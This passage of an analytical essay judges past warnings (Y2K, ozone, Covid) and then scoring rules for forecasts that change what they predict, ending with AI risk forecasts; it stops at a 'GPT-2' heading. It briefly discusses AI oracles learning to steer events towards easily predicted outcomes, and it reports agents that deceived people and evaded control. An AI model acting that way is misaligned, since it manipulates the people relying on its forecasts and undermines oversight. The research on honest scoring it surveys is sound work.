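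Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, and they show that people who prepared less had more trouble. By mid-February 2000, contractors for Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Most came from health care providers that had not upgraded their systems, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress. Some shops that hadn't installed a free update to their card software risked charging customers twice. These problems fit the theory that repairs prevented failures, but they were only a nuisance. America's 23 million small businesses, many of which had not prepared, reported few problems, and Quiggin infers that most of them successfully fixed failures as they occurred.

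### The failures that got through

The fault caused trouble before 2000. In 1992 a school in Minnesota invited Mary Bandar, aged 104, to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". In December 1999 card machines supplied by the bank HSBC began to reject cards across Britain because they checked dates four working days ahead and could not handle those in 2000.

Quiggin used such early failures to make a forecast. The consulting firm Gartner had expected 35 per cent of all failures to come in 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and the rest later that year, which meant about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also none, even if all repairs stopped. He was right, and testing a warning against its own early predictions is a good method. But the test is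 less decisive than he suggests. If the expected number of failures had been three in 1999, and so five or six in 2000, there would still have been a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 1999. Many companies had also aimed to finish their repairs by the end of 1998, so the lack of failures in 1999 is mostly evidence about systems that engineers had already repaired.

Counting the faults on the day doesn't help much. Sweden, which spent more for its size than any of the 50 countries compared, reported 87 faults, and Japan reported 47, because both had thorough reporting systems. Another 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported none to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had described several there. Some lists of faults are also doubtful. Thomas includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, one of them Spain, but the Center's *IY2KCC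 Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) mentions only two minor faults at Spanish plants and no shutdowns.

Systems that nobody had repaired are more informative. A power station in Kazakhstan couldn't afford new computers, so its staff had to control 250 devices in each unit by hand. An aluminium works in Venezuela lost a temperature monitor and carried on manually. Zambia's ministries couldn't run their January accounts because the software had the year as 1983. People coped in all these places, as Quiggin would have expected, though a country that depended on thousands of such systems at once would have found it harder. At least one failure came from the repairs. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours, which Thomas blames on a botched correction.

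The worst case Thomas describes came to light much later. Nine British hospitals used a laboratory program that had worked perfectly for a decade. From January 2000 it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, which doctors need to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody understood what had happened until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fixing on failure works only if somebody notices the failure, and a program that gives plausible wrong answers can do harm for months before anyone does.

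### The ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol

Nobody has simulated the world's economy running on unrepaired software. Setting a plant's clock forward shows what that plant would do, but the most frightening forecasts were about failures spreading from one company or network to the next. The Cooperation Center admitted that the full extent of the threat "will never be known". Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that nobody had ever evaluated the spending properly.

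Simulation has settled far more about the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere. Each chlorine atom could destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions set it free again. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so researchers can't measure the treaty's effect by comparing countries. But physicists can model the chemistry and winds, and check that the model reproduces satellite measurements of ozone when given the real emissions.

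In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues used such a model to simulate a "world avoided", in which nobody regulated these chemicals and production grew by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The holes over the poles lasted all year. In the 2050s the ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed almost to nothing within about five years. By 2060 the sunburning radiation in a northern summer had more than doubled. Rolando Garcia and colleagues found a similar collapse with a different model in 2012.

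The chemistry in these simulations is much more reliable than the economics. The 3 per cent growth rate is a guess, and it assumes that governments would have let the ozone disappear for eighty years. They would surely have acted at some point, so the figures for 2065 describe an unlikely outcome. Shorter simulations are better evidence. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that, without the agreement, the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013, and the Arctic would have had a deep hole of its own in the cold spring of 2011. Those losses would have come within 26 years of the agreement, too soon for a later treaty to have prevented much of them.

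Nobody can do the same for wars. Hegre's simulation of UN peacekeeping comes closest, but it depends on statistical patterns in past wars, which are far less stable than the chemistry of chlorine.

### Half a million deaths that did not happen

The Imperial College report of March 2020 also described what would happen without action, and many people took it for a forecast. Its figure of 510,000 deaths in Britain rested mainly on the assumptions that about 81 per cent of people would catch the virus and about 0.9 per cent of those infected would die. Together, these imply that roughly 0.7 per cent of the population, or nearly half a million people, would die. The report gave this figure for the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". It also estimated that between 5,600 and 48,000 people would die over two years under a package of strict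 measures.

When Neil Ferguson told MPs on 25 March, two days after the lockdown began, that deaths would probably stay below 20,000, he was moving from one of the report's scenarios to another. Critics who took this for an admission of error could have made a better objection a month later, because by 25 April more than 20,000 people had died in British hospitals alone. This showed that the lower estimate was too low, since the measures it assumed were in force, but it didn't test the higher estimate, because the condition that estimate assumed never held.

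We can still test parts of the no-action scenario. A large antibody survey later estimated that 0.9 per cent of the people infected in England's first wave had died, the same rate the report had assumed. The assumption that people would carry on as normal was much less accurate. In April 2020 Jasmine Gardner, Peter Kasson and colleagues built a similar model of Sweden, which had kept most shops and schools open. They expected about 96,000 deaths by the end of June under the Swedish policy. Fewer than 6,000 people died, largely because Swedes stayed at home far more than the model assumed. Sweden's death rate was still about five times Denmark's and more than ten times Norway's, so acting less did lead to more deaths.

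"No action" can therefore mean that the government does nothing or that nobody does anything, and the difference is large. The Imperial figure is for the second case. Using it to show that the lockdown saved nearly half a million lives credits the government with everything people would have done without being ordered to, including what they did because the report had frightened them. A fair estimate of the lives the lockdown saved would start from a lower death toll, which nobody knows precisely.

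### Was the response the right size?

Much of the argument over Y2K comes from confusing whether the danger was real with whether people responded to it sensibly. Thomas shows that the fault could do serious harm, which is consistent with Quiggin's finding that many people spent too much on it. Thomas himself says that the threat was exaggerated, partly by people with something to sell and partly because exaggeration was needed to get attention.

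The ozone layer is the easy case because the answer to both questions is yes. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run and bring more than $3.5 trillion in benefits. Benefits a hundred times smaller would still have exceeded the cost.

Whether the Y2K warnings were justified depends on the system. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the tax authority spent 30 million pounds on repairs, and that dealing with a failure could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper estimate, the repairs were worth making if the chance of failure without them was above 10 per cent. A chance that high seems likely, since the programs, which collected 180 billion pounds a year, were old and full of dates. A corner shop that could keep its accounts on paper for a week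 had little reason to hire a consultant.

Whether a precaution was reasonable also depends on when the decision was made. In 1997 nobody knew how many chips would fail in 2000, and factories were locking up when engineers moved their clocks forward, so a thorough search was reasonable. By late 1999 tests had shown that almost all embedded chips were safe, and a sensible government would have narrowed the search to the systems that still mattered. Quiggin was then on the board of an Australian government body that mostly produced reports and had no date-dependent systems. He recalls that official advice included checking whether the microwave ovens were compliant.

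## Scoring forecasters whose forecasts have effects

Few warnings get as much study afterwards as those about the year 2000 problem. People usually judge forecasters by a score instead.

The best-known score is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who puts the chance of war at 30 per cent gets 0.09 (0.3²) if peace holds and 0.49 (0.7²) if war breaks out. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

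Suppose the true risk is *r* and the forecaster says *p*. Her average score will be

*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*² = (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The term *r*(1 − *r*) measures how hard the event is to predict. It is 0.25 if the event is as likely as not, and close to zero if the event is almost certain to happen or not to happen. The term (*p* − *r*)² is her own error, which is zero only if she reports the true risk. Statisticians call a rule *proper* if forecasters do best under it by reporting what they believe. The proof that this rule is proper assumes that her forecast does not change the risk. The computer scientist John McCarthy explicitly stated this assumption in 1956, in an early paper on such rules.

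### When the forecast changes the risk

In the earlier example of a steady response, publishing *p* changes the risk of war to *q(p)* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, and the only forecast that stays correct is 40 per cent. Putting *q(p)* in place of *r* gives an expected score of 2*p*² − 1.7*p* + 0.6, which is lowest at *p* = 0.425. If the forecaster says 42.5 per cent, the risk is 38.75 per cent, so she overstates it by almost four points. She still scores slightly better than with the correct forecast, because the higher forecast moves the risk further from 50 per cent and makes the outcome easier to predict.

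That gain is too small to tempt anyone, but the gain can be large when a forecast is self-fulfilling. If depositors in the earlier bank example respond more gradually, the bank's chance of failure might be *q(p)* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only correct forecast is then 50 per cent, and it gets the worst expected score, 0.25. A forecast of either 0 or 100 per cent gets 0.10.

| Published forecast | Expected score if the risk is always 40% | If the risk is 0.6 − 0.5*p* | If the risk is 0.1 + 0.8*p* |
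|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.400 | 0.600 | **0.100** |
| 40% | **0.240** | 0.240 | 0.244 |
| 42.5% | 0.241 | **0.239** | 0.247 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 0.600 | 0.900 | **0.100** |

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each kind. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may follow up and prevent the return, and the prediction then counts as an error. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the death then counts as a correct prediction even if the patient could have lived.

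The Brier score can also penalize a forecaster for preventing a war. The government in the earlier example acts only if the forecast is above 50 per cent, and acting cuts the risk from 80 per cent to 10. The forecaster gets her best expected score, 0.25, by publishing exactly 50 per cent, so the government does not act. Publishing 51 per cent would prevent seven wars in every ten such crises but worsen her expected score to 0.258.

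Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness, as Chan (2022) shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. In one of Chan's models, the chance of an event moves part of the way towards whatever an expert publishes. If the expert thinks the chance is 30 per cent and knows it will move a fifth of the way towards her forecast, she gets her best expected Brier score by publishing about 23 per cent. Chan then adds auditors, who are more likely to catch and fine her the further her forecast is from her real estimate. Larger fines bring the forecast closer to that estimate, but the two match only if the real chance is 50 per cent.

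Chan proposes dropping the score and paying the expert a flat fee, so that she can influence only the fine. That may work for a bank economist whose files a court can demand. But it relies on auditors recognising a false probability, which Chan concedes may look as plausible as a true one. It is also unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

### A rule for two outcomes but not for three

Some AI researchers have proposed building oracles, AI systems that answer questions but take no actions, because they might be safer than systems that act. But an oracle trained with a proper scoring rule could learn to steer the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better rule could prevent this. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning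 that it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast has been made.

No proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast score best in every case, and when the risk responds smoothly to the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. But the steepness of the response, meaning how far the risk moves for each point added to the forecast, limits the error. Under the Brier score, the error is at most the steepness times the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. In the example of the steady response, the steepness is one half and the best-scoring forecast is 42.5 per cent, which is 7.5 points from 50. The limit is therefore 3.75 points, which equals the forecaster's error.

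If there are only two outcomes, such as war and peace, and the steepness has a known limit, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. Under the researchers' rule, the penalty for a small mistake at forecast *p* grows in proportion to *e* to the power *Kp*, and the error is at most the steepness divided by *K*. For the steady response, *K* = 10 keeps the error within five percentage points and *K* = 50 within one. But at *K* = 50, the penalty for a mistake near a forecast of two-thirds is about 4,000 times the penalty for the same mistake near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has a similar defect. They point out that nobody could realistically pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half.

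The rule also doesn't stop a forecaster from choosing among several honest forecasts. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate once published. Depending on its design, the rule gives the best score to either the highest or the lowest of these, so the newspaper could score best by publishing 90 per cent and causing the run.

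With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A conflict forecaster who distinguishes between peace, minor conflict and war already has three outcomes, and VIEWS asks for the probability of every possible death toll. When the researchers simulated five outcomes with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

They had more success when they changed what forecasters try to maximise. If a forecaster adjusts each forecast towards the last outcome, and gets no credit for moving that outcome, she can settle on a fixed point, as in the earlier retraining examples. A prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast, also ends up close to a fixed point if no trader is big enough to move the price much.

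### Forecasts that name the response

Conditional forecasts avoid the problem of a forecast changing the outcome it predicts. The UN's climate panel already publishes them, giving future temperatures for several levels of emissions. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes climate scientists' worry that if their forecasts take new climate policies into account, people will relax and the policies will lose support. With a conditional forecast, they can warn of the harm if governments do nothing and also say accurately what will happen if governments act.

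Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response it names. Suppose a forecaster says that the risk of war is 80 per cent if the government does nothing. If her warning also frightens investors into moving their money abroad, the risk may rise above 80 per cent even though the government did nothing. Her forecast would then have to specify the investors' response too.

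Ordinary scoring still fails when the forecast is conditional. Suppose a government will choose whichever of two peace plans the forecaster rates as likelier to work. Plan A works half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. If she reports these figures, the government picks A and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she reports B honestly but gives A only a 20 per cent chance, the government picks B and her expected score improves to 0.19, because B's outcome is easier to predict. Her false forecast for A is never tested, because the government never tries plan A.

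Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this in general, and they offer two fixes. One is to score the forecaster mainly on results. She gets a point if the chosen plan works, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the gap between the plans' chances of success, here 25 percentage points, so that she can't gain by steering the government to the worse plan. This works only if the government knows roughly how big the gap is and follows the forecasts. A forecaster of rare wars would also get most of her points for countries that were never in danger.

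The other repair is to subtract the part of the score that depends on how hard the event is to predict. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of war in 20 crises where governments respond in the same way, and war follows in 8 of them, or 40 per cent. The squared gap between the forecast and the actual rate is 0.01. With 20 cases, chance alone would produce a squared gap of about 0.013, so there is no sign that she was wrong. Steering governments towards outcomes that are easy to predict would no longer improve her score. However, the method needs several crises with the same response and the same underlying risk, and civil wars are seldom that alike.

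Subtracting the difficulty also gives her no reason to be careful about plan A if the government never tries it. Economists have proposed that the government sometimes pick a plan at random and divide each score by the chance of picking that plan. If it picks the less promising plan one time in ten, a score from that plan is multiplied by ten, and her best strategy is to give honest figures for both plans. But the government would have to adopt the less promising peace plan in one crisis out of ten.

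A conditional forecast can be correct and still mislead people about what their response achieves. Suppose half of all crises are grave, with a 60 per cent risk of war, and half are mild, with a 10 per cent risk. Sending envoys halves the risk in every crisis, and governments send them to 80 per cent of the grave crises and 20 per cent of the mild ones. War then follows in 25 per cent of the crises with envoys and 20 per cent of those without. A forecaster who published these two figures would be right, but anyone who read them as the effect of envoys would wrongly conclude that sending envoys makes war more likely.

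Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in *Reciprocal Scoring*. A forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives may still predict more Covid deaths if the government makes masks compulsory, because governments are most likely to do that when many people are dying. To avoid this, they asked forecasters to suppose that a policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same.

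### The dispute over decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that decision-makers use betting markets to choose between policies. One market would forecast the result if they adopt a policy, and another would forecast the result if they don't. The organisers would refund the bets in the market for the option not chosen. Hanson called government by this method *futarchy*.

Critics answer that the prices reflect what tends to accompany a decision, which may differ from what the decision causes. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* illustrated this in 2015 with an imaginary market on nuclear attack. If Kim Jong Un's survival in power made both Hillary Clinton's election and a North Korean strike more likely, traders would rate a strike as more likely if she won, even if her winning had no effect on the risk. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight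 imagines a market on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other, but they would also take the order as a sign that he was inclined to do other dangerous things.

Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if decision-makers promise to do whatever the market favours. Suppose they will toss whichever of two coins has the higher price. A contract pays a dollar if that coin lands heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B. If other traders find out that B always lands tails, its price will fall and its buyers will get their money back, so they risk very little.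 As with the peace plans, traders lose no money by being wrong about an option that nobody tries. Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can make traders bid what they believe as long as the organisers refund bets on the rejected option.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the arithmetic but says prices mislead only when new information comes out between the trading and the decision. He argues that no such information will be left if officials announce when they will decide and people with inside knowledge can trade. In an experiment based on the coin example, traders first bid B well above A, as Dynomight predicted. Organisers revealed the nature of coin B a day before the market closed, and by the close the prices were correct.

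Hanson's conditions may hold for a company choosing between two products, but they are less likely to hold in a crisis that could lead to war, when news arrives every hour and few governments would let the officials who know their plans bet on them. One reply to Dynomight's post argues that the distortion mostly affects options that are unlikely to win, because once an option is about to win, traders can no longer count on a refund and start to bid what they think it is worth. If so, a market may still identify the best policy, but its estimate of the risk under a rejected policy is unreliable, and we need that estimate to tell an averted war from a false alarm. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* adds that ordinary prediction markets don't affect what they predict, so their good record is little evidence for markets that do.

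### Forecasts that nobody reads in time

A forecaster can avoid influencing events by sealing the forecast until the period it covers is over. The ordinary Brier score then works, but nobody gets a warning. A sealed forecast also doesn't show what the risk would be if nobody acted, because governments may learn of the danger from their own embassies and act on it.

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a compromise for AI oracles. A random draw decides whether anyone reads the oracle's answer, and the oracle gets a score only when nobody does. Under the steady response, the forecaster does best by reporting the default risk of 60 per cent, because nobody reads the forecasts that count towards the score. When a government reads that figure, it reacts strongly and the risk falls to 30 per cent. If the organisers seal one forecast in ten, the average risk is 33 per cent, compared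 with 38.75 per cent under ordinary Brier scoring. The published figure is accurate if it is labelled as the default risk.

Sealing one forecast in ten leaves the people in those crises without a warning, which in this example doubles their risk. Scores would also accumulate slowly. A conflict model that gives 40 warnings a year would have four sealed ones, and if war follows one warning in twelve, the organisers would see about one war among the sealed cases every three years. Sealing forecasts of minor events, such as local riots, would be easier because withholding them does less harm.

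Forecasts over short horizons can be scored without being kept secret. Boeken and colleagues mention a project that forecast Covid-19 cases over such "brief time horizons" that new health measures could hardly affect the figures. This works for an epidemic because most people who will fall ill next week have already caught the virus. It works less well for an invasion, which the attacker can call off overnight. Forecasts over such short horizons also come too late to prevent the outcome, though they may still help hospitals or aid agencies prepare. Organisers would have to assume that people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at the long-range ones that prevention needs.

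### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasters can gain by steering toward events that are easy to predict, because easy events improve their scores. If two forecasters predict the same event and each is graded on her own score minus her rival's, the event's difficulty cancels out. Hudson (2024) proves in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this kind of zero-sum competition removes the motive to influence the decision when several experts give conditional forecasts to a decision-maker. In a simple simulated world, training AI forecasters this way made them more accurate and could remove manipulation they had already learned.

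The bank example shows why competition works. Suppose depositors respond to the average of two published forecasts. One forecaster says zero, which gave her the best Brier score when she was the only forecaster, and the other says 50 per cent. The average is 25 per cent, so the chance of failure is 30 per cent. The first forecaster is wrong by 30 points and the second by 20, so the second wins. If both say 50 per cent, neither can gain by changing. But the competition only shows which forecaster is better, and scoring it still requires an event that happens or doesn't.

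*Reciprocal scoring* doesn't need an observed outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide people with good forecasting records into separate teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median answer. If everyone expects the others to be careful and well informed, the best way to guess their answers is to work out the truth. Teams can therefore answer questions that events will never settle, such as how many lives a policy would save.

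To test reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked, researchers asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to predict ten things at the end of the month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win a prize for accuracy. A second, the reciprocal group, could win one for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. A third group was only entered in a lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. When the researchers also scored the ranges people gave around their best guesses, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

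In August 2020 two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 Covid policies would save that year. The teams couldn't communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000. Later studies also found that banning only large gatherings achieves little, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

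The teams may agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. Their combined forecast was about 110,000 Covid deaths in the United States in 2021, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecast assumed no new policy, so the error doesn't show that they were wrong about the policies, but two careful teams that made the same mistake would both have earned their prizes. The method also discourages forecasters from using information they think the other team lacks. Of the 19 participants who answered a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from what they believed, by about 15 per cent on average.

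Reciprocal scoring is still the only one of these methods that could grade a claim about a war that never happened. For example, two teams could estimate how likely war would have been in Macedonia in the 1990s without UN soldiers. They would probably read the same histories, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Forecasting human extinction

The Brier score is useless for warnings of extinction, because nobody can compute it unless humanity survives, and then the less worried forecaster always scores better. If one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent and another at 6 per cent, and humanity survives, they score 0.0001 and 0.0036, where lower is better. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore propose adding reciprocal scoring to ordinary tournaments. They think this would be worth doing even if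 it improved planning only one to five years ahead.

Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, have worked on the problem at the Forecasting Research Institute. From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of discussion and were rewarded for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The typical expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the typical superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups moved hardly any closer over months of argument, and they disagreed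 most about AI.

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Individually, neither group beat a rule that nothing would change or a rule that current trends would continue. Taking the median of all their forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but still did not clearly beat the rule that trends would continue.

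Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. The experts did better, but all four results reflect the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can also be wrong about whether it is dangerous.

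The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the most accurate participants were no more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate. The questions covered only three years and many were about slow trends, so they may have revealed little about skill. For now, short-range scores can't settle the dispute over long-range risk. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. To get results sooner, the institute has surveyed a panel of 339 experts about the future of AI roughly once a month since November 2025.

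*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looks for earlier events that would tell people most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their minds. The interviews produced 75 questions that can be settled by a fixed date. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view.

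Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and the chance of a certain AI disaster at 10 per cent. The sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to 5.5 per cent if the disaster happened and lower it to 0.5 per cent if it didn't. Weighted by their likelihood, these two estimates average to the original 1 per cent. A question is more informative if its answer could move the estimate further and if the larger move is more likely. On this measure, the questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

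Learning the answer to even the best question would have given the superforecasters only about 6 per cent as much information as knowing the final answer. The comparison also rests on eight people, most of them sceptical about AI risk, and it measures what they expect to learn, which may differ from what they would learn. The more worried experts cared more about whether developers had managed to align AI with human intentions, while the superforecasters wanted evidence of actual harm.

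Their most informative question was whether, by 2050, AI will have caused large-scale deaths and people will have responded ineffectively. Including the response makes sense because a disaster that leads to strict and effective rules is weaker evidence of extinction risk than one that people ignore. But a "no" in 2050 could then mean either that AI caused no such disaster or that it caused one and people responded effectively.

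## Whether AI risk warnings have been right so far

Some warnings about AI have already had time to come true, so we can check them now. It helps to separate forecasts of what AI will be able to do from forecasts of the harm it will cause. A forecast that AI will pass a mathematics test by the end of 2026 hardly affects the result, so we can score it like a forecast of rain. A forecast that somebody will use AI to make a dangerous virus is reflexive, because companies and governments can act on it. The separation isn't perfect, since alarm about AI may have drawn founders and money into the field, but it works for most recent forecasts.

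### Forecasts of what AI can do

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of capability forecasts, including his own, and found nearly all of them too slow.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
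| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes four times in five | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in 2024) | September 2026 |

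Superforecasters and the general public made the largest forecasting errors, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to expect progress too soon, and Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

A tally of bold predictions looks much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent, and by August only one of the five settled predictions had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the other four, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei that it would write 90 per cent of code by then, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Amodei and Altman seem to have been early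 rather than wrong, because AI agents now write most of the code at the leading companies. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are also weak evidence about forecasters in general.

Anyone who dismissed the danger because they thought powerful AI was decades away was therefore mistaken. But powerful AI doesn't have large effects straight away. Todd and most other forecasters expected little change in employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

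### What a probability of doom refers to

AI researchers often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The answer can be the default risk, which assumes no strong response to the danger, or the risk all things considered, which accounts for the chance of one. Suppose a researcher puts the default risk at 30 per cent. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that governments and companies will respond strongly, and that a strong response would remove four-fifths of the danger. Her risk all things considered is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 6, or about 13 per cent. If she says "30" on one podcast and "13" on another, listeners may think she has changed her mind.

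Few people who estimate the risk from AI say whether their figure assumes that people will act to reduce it. The philosopher Toby Ord did say in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at one in ten. He wrote that his estimates assumed people would take the risks more seriously, and that the estimates would have been substantially higher under business as usual.

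When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 per cent. Other respondents answered a narrower question, about the same outcome arising from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the respondents probably had no definite picture of what would happen, let alone of how people would respond.

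In 2016 the Swedish philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters tend to underestimate how people will respond to a threat, which he called *sleepwalk bias*. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a revolution, and others expected countries to run out of resources without looking for substitutes. Schubert thinks the bias arises because it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will act to stop it, and because people confuse predicting what will happen with warning what will happen if nobody acts. If the researcher in the example put the chance of a strong response at only 10 per cent, her risk all things considered would be about 28 per cent, nearly the same as her default risk.

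Schubert thought this was a reason to worry somewhat less about existential risk, but not to do less about it, because optimism can also be self-defeating. His evidence is a handful of cases in which people responded. There are also cases in which people had plenty of warning and failed to act, such as the collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery and the El Fasher massacre. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of warnings to find out which outcome is more common. Schubert later added that people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster when they can't see it in time or can't do much once they see it. Both may be true of AI if its abilities keep growing faster than most people expect and no company can slow down alone.

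### Seven warnings and their results

The four tests that help with the year 2000 problem also apply here, but one of them requires a validated model of the danger, and nobody has one for any of these dangers. The verdicts therefore rest on the other three tests: whether anybody has demonstrated the mechanism, whether those who took less action suffered more, and whether there were partial failures.

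| Warning | Harm predicted | By when | What people did | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Mass-produced fake news, spam and impersonation | No date | OpenAI held back the full model for nine months | False alarm for GPT-2, later fulfilled by stronger models |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | No date | No company announced a pause | Undecidable |
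| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | No date | Summits, testing institutes, some laws | Not yet due |
| Election deepfakes | Fakes mislead voters and discredit results | 2024 | Company rules, limits on cloned voices | Mostly false alarm |
| Biological weapons, 2023 | Many more people able to attack on a large scale | 2025 to 2026 | Filters on the leading models from May 2025 | Possibly averted |
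| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI escapes human control | 2027 to 2030 | Little so far | Not yet due |
| Agents acting against instructions | AI deceives people and evades control | No date | Companies cut off internet access in 2026 | Fulfilled on a small scale, catastrophe not yet due |

### GPT-2

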